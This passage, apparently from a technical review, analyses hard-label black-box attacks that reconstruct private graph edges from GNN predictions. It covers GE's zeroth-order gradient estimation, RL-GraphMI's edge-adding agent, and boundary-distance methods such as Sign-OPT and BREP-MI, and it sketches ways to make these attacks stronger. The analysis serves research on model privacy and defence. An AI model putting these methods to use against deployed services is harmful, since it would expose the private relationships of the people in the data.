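The first direction gives a slope of −0.25/0.02 = −12.5. With six pairs and two directions, $d/q$ is 3, so the estimated gradient is −22.5 for the pair 1–2 and −30 for the pair 3–4, ignoring the penalties. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update would add 2.25 and 3 to the two weights, and clipping would then set both to 1, which recovers the true graph.

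This was partly luck. Edge 3–4 had nothing to do with the flip, but it received the larger update because the direction happened to have a larger entry there. If the first direction had been (0.60, −0.80), the same flip would have pushed 3–4 down and left it at zero. Over many directions these accidental contributions cancel, while the contributions to 1–2 keep the right sign. GE therefore needs predicted labels to flip, and enough directions for the accidental contributions to cancel.

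### Queries with negative friendships

Every entry of a random direction is nonzero, so GE submits unusual graphs in which every pair of nodes has a weight. When the candidate graph is empty, about half of these weights are negative. On Cora, one query would contain 3.7 million tiny positive and negative weights, whereas the real graph has 5,429 edges.

A GCN can process such a table, but a service that accepts a list of edges, each present or absent, cannot accept an edge with a weight of −0.000005. Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 would make the two queries identical and remove the signal. An attacker could replace the negative weights with zeros, but the positive weights would still be fractions.

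GE therefore needs more access than the hard-label setting usually implies. The model returns only predicted labels, but it must accept weighted graphs as input. An operator could block this form of the attack by rejecting graphs that are dense or have negative weights. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this requirement, though they list detecting adversarial queries as a possible defence.

### One hundred directions among millions of pairs

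Each direction has length 1, so if it covers $d$ pairs, its typical entry is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Covering more pairs makes the change to each edge smaller and the gradient estimate less accurate. The estimate is a combination of $q$ random directions, which together capture only about a fraction $q/d$ of the gradient's squared length. When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about $\sqrt{q/d}$, where 1 would mean a perfect direction.

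The figures below are calculated from the dataset sizes and default settings in Zhang and colleagues' paper, but they do not appear there. The cosines assume a smooth loss that the attacker can measure exactly.

| | Cora | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of nodes, $d$ | 3,665,278 | 8,515 |
| Typical change per edge at $\mu = 0.01$ | 0.000005 | 0.0001 |
| Cosine from one step's 100 directions | 0.005 | 0.11 |
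| Cosine from averaging all 10,000 directions | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the gradient stays constant through all 100 steps and ignores clipping, but it still shows a clear difference between the two datasets. On Brazil, the attacker tries more directions in total than there are pairs of airports, and could estimate the gradient of a smooth loss fairly well. On Cora, the 10,000 directions cover 0.3% of the dimensions.

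The small changes per edge also make label flips rare. Each paper in Cora belongs to 2,707 pairs, and a perturbation changes all of them at once, some up and some down. The vector of these changes has a length of about 0.0003. In the toy graph, correcting node 2's label from an empty graph took a weight of 0.27 on one edge, even though the prediction was not confident. Only nodes with two classes almost exactly tied are likely to flip.

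### When a poor estimate is good enough

Other work on zeroth-order optimisation treats the number of variables as the main obstacle. Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018), in *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, note that ordinary gradient descent converges at a rate that doesn't depend on this number, while any method that estimates gradients from function values needs a number of queries that grows at least linearly with it. For the same reason, *AutoZOOM* (2018) attacks image classifiers by using an auto-encoder to search over fewer variables than there are pixels.

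GraphMI also has an auto-encoder, but uses it to rescore the edges after the search, not to reduce the number of variables. A graph version of AutoZOOM's idea might give each node a short vector and compute the edge weights from these vectors. With 16 numbers per node, Cora would need 43,328 variables instead of 3.7 million, and the cosine from 100 directions would rise from 0.005 to about 0.05.

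There are exceptions to the dimension rule. *Unraveling Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) describes a growing body of work that uses zeroth-order methods to fine-tune large language models, which have far more parameters than Cora has pairs, mainly because these methods need much less memory. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) offers an explanation for such cases. The number of queries needed can depend on a smaller "effective dimension" when a few components account for most of the difficulty. It measures effective dimension through the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

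Something similar might help GE on Cora. Real graphs are sparse, and a good AUC only requires true edges to rank above non-edges, so the estimate doesn't have to be accurate overall. Suppose the true gradient had the same value for all 5,429 real edges and were zero for every other pair. The estimate from a single step would rank a random true edge above a random non-edge about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Averaging over 100 steps would raise this to about 83%, even though the averaged estimate would have a cosine of only 0.05 (calculated with the same assumptions as the table). So the low cosine does not by itself rule out a good AUC.

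But this hypothetical gradient is far better than the real one. GraphMI's search with the exact gradient of the cross-entropy reaches an AUC of only 82.5 on Cora before the auto-encoder rescores the edges. Balasubramanian and Ghadimi give an improved guarantee for functions that depend on only $s$ of the $d$ variables. For non-convex losses, the number of function evaluations it needs grows with $(s \log d)^2$ instead of $d$. Ignoring constants, this helps on Cora only if fewer than about 130 of the 3.7 million node pairs affect the loss. A sparse graph does not ensure this, because adding a wrong edge also changes predictions.

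The methods that succeed in high dimensions also work with a loss that changes gradually. The error rate doesn't.

### A loss made of flat steps

As the edge weights vary, the error rate stays constant until the number of correct labels changes, and then it jumps by at least 1/N. Its gradient is therefore zero wherever the error rate is constant and undefined at the jumps.

Zhang and colleagues support GE with a convergence theorem that assumes the loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance moved. The theorem also assumes that the loss is differentiable and that its gradient is Lipschitz continuous. The error rate meets neither assumption, because moving an edge weight by a billionth can flip a label, which changes the error rate by 1/2,708 on Cora. The theorem would better suit an attacker who could see class probabilities, though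 the kinks in ReLU would still violate the second assumption.

Random perturbation softens the steps somewhat. On average, the two-point formula gives the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the original loss averaged over a small ball around the candidate graph, and the proof relies on this fact. Averaging turns a step into a ramp, so the smoothed error rate can have a useful gradient near a boundary. This is why the pair 1–2 gets consistent credit at a weight of 0.264 in the toy example. Farther from the boundary, the smoothed loss is as flat as the original, which is why the toy attack gets stuck at the empty graph.

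Chen, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Nonsmooth Composite Optimization*, use the same two-point estimate and prove convergence for losses with kinks, including those of ReLU networks. Their convergence target is weaker than a zero gradient and requires, roughly, that some weighted average of the gradients near the final point be small. They still assume Lipschitz continuity, so their guarantees also exclude losses with jumps. Their bounds on the number of function evaluations grow with $d^{3/2}$, which is about seven billion on Cora before accounting for the desired accuracy.

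### A bound that never reaches zero

Suppose that the assumptions did hold. The theorem concerns the clipped gradient $P$, which is the distance that an update actually moves the graph, divided by the learning rate. If the attacker picks one of the $T$ steps at random, with probabilities that depend on the learning rates, the expected squared length of $P$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert P\rVert^2\right] = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{d+q}{q}\right).$$

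The first term shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows, but the second doesn't depend on $T$. With 100 directions per step, the second term is about 36,654 on Cora and 86 on Brazil (calculated from the published settings). Only using more directions would reduce it, but not below 1. The $O$ notation omits constants, so these numbers don't predict the gradient's actual size. But because the second term never reaches zero, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gradient converges to zero.

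The proof reveals a bigger problem. One of its steps bounds the expected squared length of the estimated gradient, before clipping, by

$$\frac{(c_1 d + 4q)\,L_1^2}{4q},$$

where $L_1$ is the Lipschitz constant and $c_1$ is another constant. As $T$ grows, the theorem's final bound approaches exactly this number. But clipping can only shorten an update, so the clipped gradient already satisfies this bound at any candidate graph, including the empty one. In the long run, then, the theorem guarantees nothing that an attacker wouldn't get by staying at the starting point.

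Leftover error terms like this one are common in zeroth-order optimization. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Projected Gradient Descent for Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues) analyses the type of search that GE uses, and Zhang and colleagues take two steps of their proof from it. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) presents a faster method that also has an error term left over from the random two-point estimates. That method still worked in an attack on an image classifier, where it found perturbations with 30% less distortion than the standard zeroth-order method when it used 30 directions, and 6% less when it used 10. GE could therefore work despite its weak bound, though the bound gives no reason to expect that it will.

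The default settings only partly fit the theorem. The theorem requires a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the default of 0.1 equals $1/\sqrt{100}$. It also requires a step $\mu$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{dq}$, which is about 0.00005 on Cora and 0.001 on Brazil if the constant is 1. Zhang and colleagues list a single default of 0.01, which is about 190 times the Cora value and 9 times the Brazil value.

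### How far one flip moves the graph

The factor $d$ also makes the size of the updates awkward. Suppose that on Cora only one of the 100 directions changes the error rate, and only by one node. The change of 1/2,708 is divided by 0.02 and multiplied by $d/q$, which is about 36,653, so the estimated gradient has a length of about 677. Its typical entry, with one entry per pair of nodes, is 0.35, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the update changes a typical edge weight by 0.035.

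If the graph starts empty, about half of the changes are negative and are clipped to zero. The other half, about 1.8 million pairs, become weak edges. Their weights add up to about 38 for each node, compared with a weight of 1 for the node's own features. These figures are calculated from the published formula and defaults. Each node would receive roughly the average of the features of half the nodes, and the resulting graph would be mostly noise.

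The penalties would not correct this quickly. If each node's features are scaled to length 1, the smoothness penalty lowers an edge weight by at most 0.0002 per step. A run on Cora that followed the published description exactly would therefore stay at the empty graph unless a predicted label flipped, in which case it would jump to a dense random graph. Zhang and colleagues may have avoided this by rescaling the estimate or using a smaller learning rate for GE, but they list 0.1 as the default and don't mention a separate value.

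### What the tests of $\mu$, $q$ and convergence show

Zhang and colleagues varied both settings on Cora. They tried values of $\mu$ from 0.0025 to 0.08 and found the best performance at 0.01. They attribute this to large steps biasing the estimate and small steps adding random noise.

The noise part of this explanation is consistent with a loss that changes in steps. With a smooth loss and exact measurements, a smaller $\mu$ would not add noise. With hard labels, halving $\mu$ roughly halves the number of flips but doubles the weight of each, because the formula divides by $2\mu$. The average stays about the same and the variance doubles. The smallest value tested is still about 50 times the 0.00005 that the theorem suggests for Cora. By this reasoning, going that low would make the estimate much noisier.

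They also varied $q$ from 12 to 400. More directions gave better results but took longer to run, so they chose 100 as a compromise. By the same calculation as before, the cosine on Cora would rise from about 0.002 to 0.010 over this range, so the estimate would be almost perpendicular to the true gradient even at $q = 400$.

These tests are the best evidence that the queries contribute to GE's score on Cora. If the score came entirely from node features, changing $\mu$ or $q$ should have made no difference.

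The convergence test is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues plotted the length of the estimated gradient during the attack, found that it fell to zero, and concluded that the theorem was "verified empirically". But the theorem allows the gradient to stay large indefinitely, so it doesn't predict this fall. They also plotted the unclipped estimate, although the theorem is about the clipped one.

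When the loss is an error rate, a zero gradient estimate is weak evidence about the quality of the reconstruction. It means that none of the perturbations changed the number of correct labels, which happens wherever the loss is flat, whether the loss is high or low. In the toy attack, the estimate is zero from the first step, when one label is wrong and no edges have been recovered. On Cora, the error-rate part of the estimate is either zero or has a length of roughly 677 or more, so a plot that settles near zero would mean that the label flips have stopped.

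### Where the 84.5 might come from

Zhang and colleagues leave out two details that could change how one interprets the result. The first is how GE handles the smoothness and sparsity penalties. Their formula applies the two-point estimate to the whole attack loss, which would obscure the penalties' gradients with the same noise as the rest of the loss. But the attacker could just as easily differentiate the penalties exactly. The attack would then use feature similarity, through the smoothness penalty, without that noise, and feature similarity alone is already a strong baseline on Cora.

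It is also unclear whether GE uses GraphMI's auto-encoder, which needs hidden vectors that a hard-label attacker doesn't have. The attacker might train a substitute model on the features and labels they have and use its hidden layer instead, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe this. If GE used the target model's hidden layer, it was not a hard-label attack.

The published scores suggest that GE uses some form of auto-encoder. GraphMI's exact-gradient search without an auto-encoder scores 82.5 on Cora and 85.6 on Citeseer, while GE scores 84.5 and 86.5. It would be surprising if a search with a crude loss and an extremely noisy gradient beat the same search with the exact gradient on both datasets, though it's possible, because neither search optimises AUC directly and the differences are only one or two points. An auto-encoder would easily explain the scores, because it could produce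 a reasonable ranking from the features even if the search had barely left the empty graph.

The paper links to a public GraphMI code repository in its account of the earlier white-box experiments. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the repository also includes the hard-label attacks.

Brazil is a better test of whether the queries themselves reveal edges. Its airports have one-hot IDs, so feature similarity can't help identify edges, and the search has only 8,515 variables. GE scored 78.2, about eight points below GraphMI but well above the 67.2 of the best simple baseline. Some of this performance could come from an auto-encoder built on the target's weights. But at this size, the gradient estimate is at least accurate enough to be useful whenever labels flip.

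## Getting a stronger signal from hard labels

An attack guided by the error rate gets no signal until a label flips. The same problem arises in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, when the classifier returns only labels. One solution is to measure how far an input can move in a given direction before its label changes. Unlike the label, this distance usually varies gradually with the direction.

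### The distance to a label change

For an image $x_0$ with label $y_0$, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, define the distance in direction $\theta$ as

$$g(\theta)=\min\left\{\lambda>0 : f\!\left(x_0+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)\neq y_0\right\},$$

where $f$ is the predicted label. Their attack, OPT, looks for the direction with the smallest distance, because that gives the smallest change that fools the classifier. To compute $g$, the attacker takes coarse steps until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the last two points.

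In a one-dimensional example on the toy graph, the attacker starts with no edges and raises only the weight of edge 1–2. Node 2 switches from class B to its known label, A, at a weight of 0.268. With steps of 0.1, the attacker gets B at 0.1 and 0.2, and A at 0.3. A binary search then tries 0.25 (B), 0.275 (A) and so on. Seven halvings shrink the interval to less than 0.001, so the attacker finds the boundary to that precision in ten queries. GE's perturbations of the same empty graph never change a label.

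If the direction also includes the wrong edge 2–3, at a tenth of the weight of edge 1–2, the distance rises to 0.309. From this increase, the attacker can infer that edge 2–3 pushes the model's prediction for node 2 away from its known label.

OPT estimates the gradient of $g$ from random directions, much as GE does with its loss, but computing each value of $g$ takes several queries. On ImageNet photographs, it used an average of 237,342 queries per image to reach an average distortion of 3.11, while a white-box attack reached 1.94. The convergence proof assumes that $g$ has a Lipschitz continuous gradient, which is more plausible for a distance than for an error rate. OPT deals with the flat loss, but the number of steps in the bound still grows in proportion to the number of variables.

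### One query per direction

An attacker can tell whether a new direction is better with one query, without measuring its exact distance. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) queries the new direction at the old distance. If the label has changed, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and if not, it is farther away. In the toy example, the attacker already knows that the distance along edge 1–2 is 0.268. They query the direction that includes 2–3 at the same length and find node 2 still in class B, so including 2–3 lengthens the distance.

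Sign-OPT repeats this for $Q$ random directions $u_q$ and adds them up:

$$\hat{g}=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta+\epsilon u_q)-g(\theta)\big)\,u_q .$$

It uses 200 directions per step and runs the full distance search only after updating $\theta$. With 30,000 queries per ImageNet image, it reached an average distortion of 2.99, compared with 16.77 for OPT. With 160,000 queries, it got 90% of images below a distortion of 3, compared with 80% for the white-box baseline.

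Keeping only the sign loses surprisingly little. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, show that with $q$ perpendicular random directions in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient averages

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2(q-1)}{\pi}+1\right).$$

Exact slopes would give a squared cosine of $q/d$, and signs keep about 64% of that when $q$ is large. Each sign also takes one query instead of GE's two. With the 200 queries GE uses per step, signs would give a cosine of about 0.006 on Cora and 0.12 on Brazil (calculated from the formula for signs). GE's figures were 0.005 and 0.11, but those assumed a smooth loss, which GE doesn't have.

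The dimension remains a problem. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 in one step would take about 3,300 queries on Brazil and 1.4 million on Cora.

### Query costs in 2026

Recent attacks on image classifiers need far fewer queries, mostly because they use prior knowledge about images or models. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which chooses its starting direction from the frequencies in the image, without any queries. It then flips the direction's signs in blocks of neighbouring pixels, which reduces the number of variables from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000.

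DPAttack fooled a standard ImageNet model on 55% of images within 50 queries and 92% within 500, compared with 22.5% and 87.5% for the strongest earlier method. These tests limited the change to each pixel rather than the total distortion, so the results aren't directly comparable with Sign-OPT's.

An attacker can also get prior knowledge from a substitute model whose gradients it can compute. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, gradients from two substitutes reduced the average distortion after 2,000 queries from 46.6 to 9.9. Similarly, an edge attacker could train a substitute GNN on the known features and labels, using a graph guessed from feature similarity. But the substitute's gradients might then lead the search back towards that guess.

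### Fooling a graph classifier

*A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied boundary distances to GNNs that give one label to a whole graph, such as those that detect malware from a graph of a program's structure. The attacker starts with a known graph and tries to change its label by adding or deleting as few edges as possible.

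The attack gives each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, and adds or removes the edge if the number is at least 0.5. Every query is therefore an ordinary graph with whole edges, which a service could accept more easily than GE's tiny negative weights. The attacker moves along a direction $\Theta$ until the label changes, at distance $g(\Theta)$, and tries to minimise

$$p(\Theta)=\left\lVert \mathrm{clip}\big(g(\Theta)\,\bar{\Theta}-0.5\big)\right\rVert_1 ,$$

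where $\bar{\Theta}$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and the clip function resets values below 0 to 0 and above 1 to 1.

This adds up how far the numbers exceed 0.5, as a substitute for counting the changed edges, but it isn't always a good one. Mu and colleagues compare two directions with equal boundary distances. One reaches the boundary at (0.61, 0.35) and changes one edge, and the other reaches it at (0.5, 0.5) and changes two. The sum is 0.11 for the first and 0 for the second, so minimising it would favour the direction that changes more edges.

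To estimate the gradient of $p$, the attacker picks a new direction and computes, without any queries, the point along it where $p$ would equal its current value. One query at that point shows whether the label has already changed, which gives the sign of the change in $p$. Mu and colleagues average 100 of these signs per step. The table shows their results against GIN, a standard graph classifier, with and without this shortcut.

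| Dataset | Average nodes | Success rate | Edges changed | Queries with signs | Queries without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL (images) | 22 | 92% | 4.3 | 1,622 | 9,859 |
| IMDB (social networks) | 20 | 82% | 16.2 | 1,800 | 12,943 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 30 | 89% | 7.2 | 1,822 | 10,305 |

The shortcut saved more than 80% of the queries, and the success rates were the same without it. With the same number of queries, random changes succeeded on only 9% of COIL graphs. RL-S2V, an earlier attack based on reinforcement learning, also did worse. On IMDB, with a 15% limit on changes, it succeeded less than 40% of the time, compared with 72% for Mu and colleagues' attack.

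The text describes the limit on changes as a share of the graph's edges, but the formula divides by the number of node pairs, which makes the limit looser. The default limit of 20% would allow 87 changes to a 30-node molecule, although the average molecule has only 32 edges. The attack usually needed far fewer changes.

The graphs are also far smaller than is usual in edge reconstruction. Thirty nodes form 435 pairs, so 100 signs would give a cosine of about 0.38 for a smooth objective, roughly 90 times the value on Cora.

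### Moving away from the boundary

A point just across a decision boundary gets a new label but may be a poor example of the new class. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for points far from any boundary. Its attack, BREP-MI, tries to recover a typical face for a person a face-recognition model can identify.

The attacker trains an image generator on public photographs of other people, then samples from it until the target model labels an image as the intended person. They query points on a small sphere around this sample in the generator's input space and move away from the points that the model labels as someone else. Once the whole sphere falls inside the intended person's class, they enlarge it and repeat. The attack returns the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the class.

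In the toy graph, suppose edge 1–2 has a weight of 0.3, which already gives node 2 the right label. The attacker perturbs the weight by 0.1 in each direction and gets class B at 0.2 and class A at 0.4, so it increases the weight. GE's perturbations are much smaller, so both queries would return the same label here.

For linear models, Kahla and colleagues prove that the average estimated direction approaches the true gradient as the sphere grows. For nonlinear models the guarantee improves with the radius only up to a point. In their experiments, BREP-MI beat an attack that used confidence scores and nearly matched a white-box attack. But it relies heavily on a generator that keeps the search among realistic faces. An edge attacker would need a comparable generator of realistic graphs, and a typical graph would not be enough, because the attacker wants to know which specific people are friends.

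*Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) converts boundary distances into estimated confidence scores and trains a second model to reconstruct data records from those scores. The same conversion might let an attacker who sees only hard labels use edge attacks that need class probabilities.

### From one boundary to millions of pairs

An adversarial attack can stop once it finds one sufficiently small change that crosses a decision boundary, and many changes may work. Reconstruction has to rank every pair of nodes, and Cora has 3.7 million pairs. The smallest change that produces a correct label may also use the wrong edges, because it favours the neighbours that move the prediction most, even if they aren't the real ones.

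Edge attackers have an advantage because every query returns a label for every node. GE loses most of this information by combining the errors into a single rate. On an empty candidate graph, a small new edge mainly affects the two nodes it joins, so label flips at one Cora node mostly give information about the 2,707 pairs that include it. If the attacker estimated a separate gradient for each node using only those pairs, 100 directions would give a cosine of about 0.19 instead of 0.005 (calculated for a smooth loss with exact measurements).

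An attacker could also test each pair of nodes in isolation. If a query divides Cora's nodes into 1,354 separate pairs, each node's label depends only on itself and its partner, and 2,707 such queries cover every possible pair once. Seven more rounds of 2,707 queries each, used for binary search, would locate each label boundary to within 0.01, if there is only one between edge weights 0 and 1. The total is 21,656 queries, compared with the 20,000 that GE uses at its default settings (both calculated).

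This would measure the model's reactions accurately, but it might not identify many edges. In the toy graph, 1–2 is the only pair that changes a label at any weight below 1. The other five pairs, including the true edge 3–4, would tie, giving an AUC of 0.75.

Balasubramanian and Ghadimi's guarantee for losses that depend on only a few variables offers another way to limit the effect of the dimension $d$. The attacker doesn't need to know which variables matter, because ordinary zeroth-order gradient descent can exploit the sparsity if only the step size is changed. Intuitively, random noise spreads thinly over all the variables. Its total length grows with $\sqrt{d}$, but its largest entry grows only with about $\sqrt{\log d}$, so a few large gradient entries can still stand out.

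The assumption is a poor fit for a loss over the whole graph, since wrong edges affect it too. It is more realistic for a single node's prediction, which on a nearly empty graph depends mainly on the pairs that include the node. But on Cora each node is in 2,707 pairs, and the bound for non-convex losses would help only up to roughly 130. For convex losses the equivalent limit is about 16,000 (calculated from the published bounds, ignoring constants), but a GNN's loss isn't convex in the edge weights. It would be more useful to exploit the attacker's existing knowledge of which pairs include each node.

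None of these papers combines boundary distances, separate node labels and sparsity to reconstruct edges. Mu and colleagues attack graphs they already have, while Kahla's and Ye's groups recover data records. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes no hard-label attacks, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the comparison also omits the two attacks by Zhang and colleagues.

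## Training an agent to add edges one at a time

RL-GraphMI, the second hard-label attack by Zhang and colleagues, builds the candidate graph one edge at a time. After adding each edge, the attacker queries the model and checks whether the share of correct labels has changed. Every query contains only whole edges, so the attack could work on a service that rejects GE's fractional and negative weights. But it needs many more queries than GE and was more accurate on only one of the five datasets in the comparison.

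### States, actions and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action worked. One run from start to finish is an episode. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step, it moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimated Q-value in the new state.

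In RL-GraphMI, the state is the partly built graph together with the known labels, and an action adds an edge. A two-layer GCN encodes the graph, and a small neural network encodes the labels. Together they give each node $v$ a vector $e(v)$, and the average of these vectors, $e(s)$, represents the whole state.

Choosing an edge directly would mean comparing about 3.7 million Q-values per step on Cora. RL-GraphMI instead picks a first node and then a second, which takes 2,708 + 2,707 = 5,415 comparisons. Each choice has its own Q function:

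$$Q^{(1)}(s,u)=W_1^{(1)}\,\sigma\!\left(W_2^{(1)}[\,e(u)\,\Vert\,e(s)\,]\right),$$

$$Q^{(2)}(s,u,v)=W_1^{(2)}\,\sigma\!\left(W_2^{(2)}[\,e(v)\,\Vert\,e(u)\,\Vert\,e(s)\,]\right).$$

Here $u$ is the first node, $v$ is the second, the $W$ matrices are trainable weights, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\Vert$ joins vectors end to end. The two-step choice comes from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), which defines the value of a first node as the value of the best edge the agent could complete from it.

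The reduction applies only to the agent's choice. Zhang and colleagues still give the attack's computational complexity as $N^2\Delta T$ for $N$ nodes, $\Delta$ edges and $T$ episodes.

### The training loop

With the default settings, the attack runs like this:

```
start both Q functions with random weights
repeat for 100 episodes:
    remove all edges
    until the graph has the estimated number of edges:
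        first node: random with probability epsilon, otherwise highest Q1
        second node: random with probability epsilon, otherwise highest Q2
        add the edge and query the model
        reward = +1 if accuracy is at least as high as before, otherwise -1
        store the old state, the edge, the reward and the new state
        train the Q functions on a random batch of stored steps
        every 10 steps, copy the current weights to the target network
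return the graph
```

The random choices make the agent try edges that it would not choose based on its current Q-values. The stored steps form a replay memory. Consecutive steps in an episode are very similar, so training on a random batch from the memory gives the networks more varied examples.

For each stored step, training reduces the squared error

$$\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)^2,$$

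where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the new state. $\hat{Q}$ is the target network, an older copy of the Q functions. It keeps the target from moving every time the weights change. Zhang and colleagues also clip the error to between −1 and 1.

The paper does not give values for $\epsilon$ or $\gamma$, or the sizes of the memory and the batches. The value of $\epsilon$ matters because the algorithm returns the graph from the last episode, in which the agent is still exploring. If $\epsilon$ were 0.1, about 19% of the edges in that graph would have at least one randomly chosen end. An attacker could avoid this by running a final episode without exploration, or by keeping the graph with the highest accuracy.

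### One episode on five nodes

This example adds a fifth node, with features (0.5, 0), to the toy graph. The true edges are 1–2, 3–4 and 4–5, and the known labels are A, A, B, B, B. The toy GCN predicts all five labels correctly on the true graph but gets nodes 2 and 5 wrong on an empty graph.

The attacker knows that the graph has three edges. A table of Q-values replaces the neural networks to keep the arithmetic simple. Every value starts at 0, and each update moves a value halfway to its target. The discount factor is 0.9, which *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also uses for a similar agent.

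| Step | Edge added | Labels returned | Correct | Reward | Q-value of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A, B, B, B, A | 3 of 5 | | |
| 1 | 2–3 (wrong) | A, B, B, B, A | 3 of 5 | +1 | 0 → 0.5 |
| 2 | 1–2 (true) | A, B, B, B, A | 3 of 5 | +1 | 0 → 0.5 |
| 3 | 4–5 (true) | A, B, B, B, B | 4 of 5 | +1 | 0 → 0.5 |

The episode takes four queries, including one for the empty graph. Later episodes take three, because the attacker can reuse the answer for the empty graph. At each step, the target is the reward of 1 plus 0.9 times the best value in the next state. That value is still 0, so the target is 1. All three edges therefore get a Q-value of 0.5, although one is wrong and only the last corrected a label.

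If the agent had added edge 1–4 in step 3, node 1 would have switched to class B. Accuracy would have fallen to two out of five, and the reward would have been −1.

### Rewarding edges that change nothing

Zhang and colleagues write that an action earns +1 if it can "increase the accuracy" and −1 otherwise. But their formula also gives +1 when accuracy stays the same, so any sequence of edges that never lowers accuracy earns the highest possible reward, even if it never raises accuracy.

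On the five-node graph, the highest possible total is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. Adding the three true edges earns this total, and so does the episode in the table. The agent could also earn it by joining nodes 2, 3 and 4 in a triangle. Only one of the triangle's edges is true, and accuracy stays at three out of five throughout. More training wouldn't help, because a perfect Q-learner would give the wrong edge 2–3 a value of 2.71 at the start, the same as each true edge.

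The agent might be able to earn rewards without building a graph. Zhang and colleagues write that it adds an edge between the two chosen nodes "if there was no edge". If the agent picks a pair that already has an edge, the graph doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same and the formula gives a reward of +1. An implementation could prevent this by excluding such pairs, but the published algorithm doesn't include this rule.

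A strict version of the reward, as in the text, would have a different problem. Once the agent has added 1–2 and 4–5, all five labels are correct, so every further edge earns −1, and the true edge 3–4 gets the same penalty as an edge that makes labels wrong. A reward of +1 for a rise, 0 for a tie and −1 for a fall would avoid both problems. The true graph could then earn 1.9, compared with 0.81 for the episode in the table and 0 for the triangle. But a graph with 3–5 in place of 3–4 could earn just as much as the true graph, because it also produces the right labels.

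Zhang and colleagues chose a two-valued reward because accuracy may hardly differ between consecutive states, and using it directly as the reward could slow training. But this reward doesn't reflect the size of each change, so the agent receives the same penalty for an edge that makes 50 labels wrong as for an edge that makes one label wrong.

### How often one edge changes a label

The tie rule matters more when ties are common. At the start of an episode, whether a tie occurs depends largely on which nodes the agent joins. If two nodes are connected only to each other, a GCN averages their vectors in each layer and gives both the same output. If their predicted labels were different before, at least one must change, so joining two correctly labelled nodes from different classes always lowers accuracy and earns a reward of −1. When both nodes have the same correct label, joining them usually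 changes neither prediction, and the agent gets +1 for the tie.

The early rewards therefore mostly show whether two nodes share a class, which the attacker already knows from the labels. This helps if edges tend to join nodes of the same class, but it doesn't narrow the search much. If Cora's seven classes were equally large, about 520,000 pairs would have matching labels, or nearly 100 for every true citation (calculated from the published counts).

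The rewards can reveal more when the model gets a node wrong without its neighbours, as with nodes 2 and 5 in the example. Adding an edge that corrects such a node gives some evidence about which neighbours it needs. But the tie rule gives that edge the same +1 as an edge that has no effect.

Later in the episode, nodes have more neighbours, so one more edge makes less difference to each. Dai and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much one edge matters. For each test node in Cora, they deleted one edge within two steps of it. Deleting a random edge reduced a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 78.5%. Even trying every such edge and deleting the most damaging one reduced it only to 70.7%.

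These results are for deleting edges rather than adding them, and they count only the effect on one target node. A new edge can also affect the neighbours of both its ends, which makes about ten nodes in total given Cora's average of four neighbours per node. If each node has a few percent chance of switching labels, most edges added late in the episode would change no labels, although a sizeable minority would. RL-GraphMI would then give most of these late edges +1 whether they were right or wrong.

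### Mistakes that stay in the graph

RL-GraphMI can add edges but not remove them, whereas GraphMI and GE can both lower the weight of an edge that proves unhelpful. In the five-node example, adding the true edge 1–2 to an empty graph would have corrected node 2 immediately. With the wrong edge 2–3 already in place, node 2 stays in class B after the agent adds 1–2, so the benefit of the correct edge doesn't show. The wrong edge also takes up one of the only three edges the graph can have.

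The agent starts over in the next episode, but it may not learn to avoid the mistake. The tie rule gave it a reward for adding edge 2–3, and the harm from that edge appears only in later steps. Discounting makes such delayed harm hard to learn on a large graph. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps later counts for only 0.5% of its value, and an episode on Cora should take 5,429 steps.

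The state also becomes less informative as the graph grows. RL-GraphMI represents the whole graph by the average of its node vectors. On Cora, each node's vector contributes only 1/2,708 of that average, so adding an edge hardly changes it. The agent still receives the vectors of the two nodes it is considering, which depend on their features, labels and nearby edges, but has little information about the rest of the graph.

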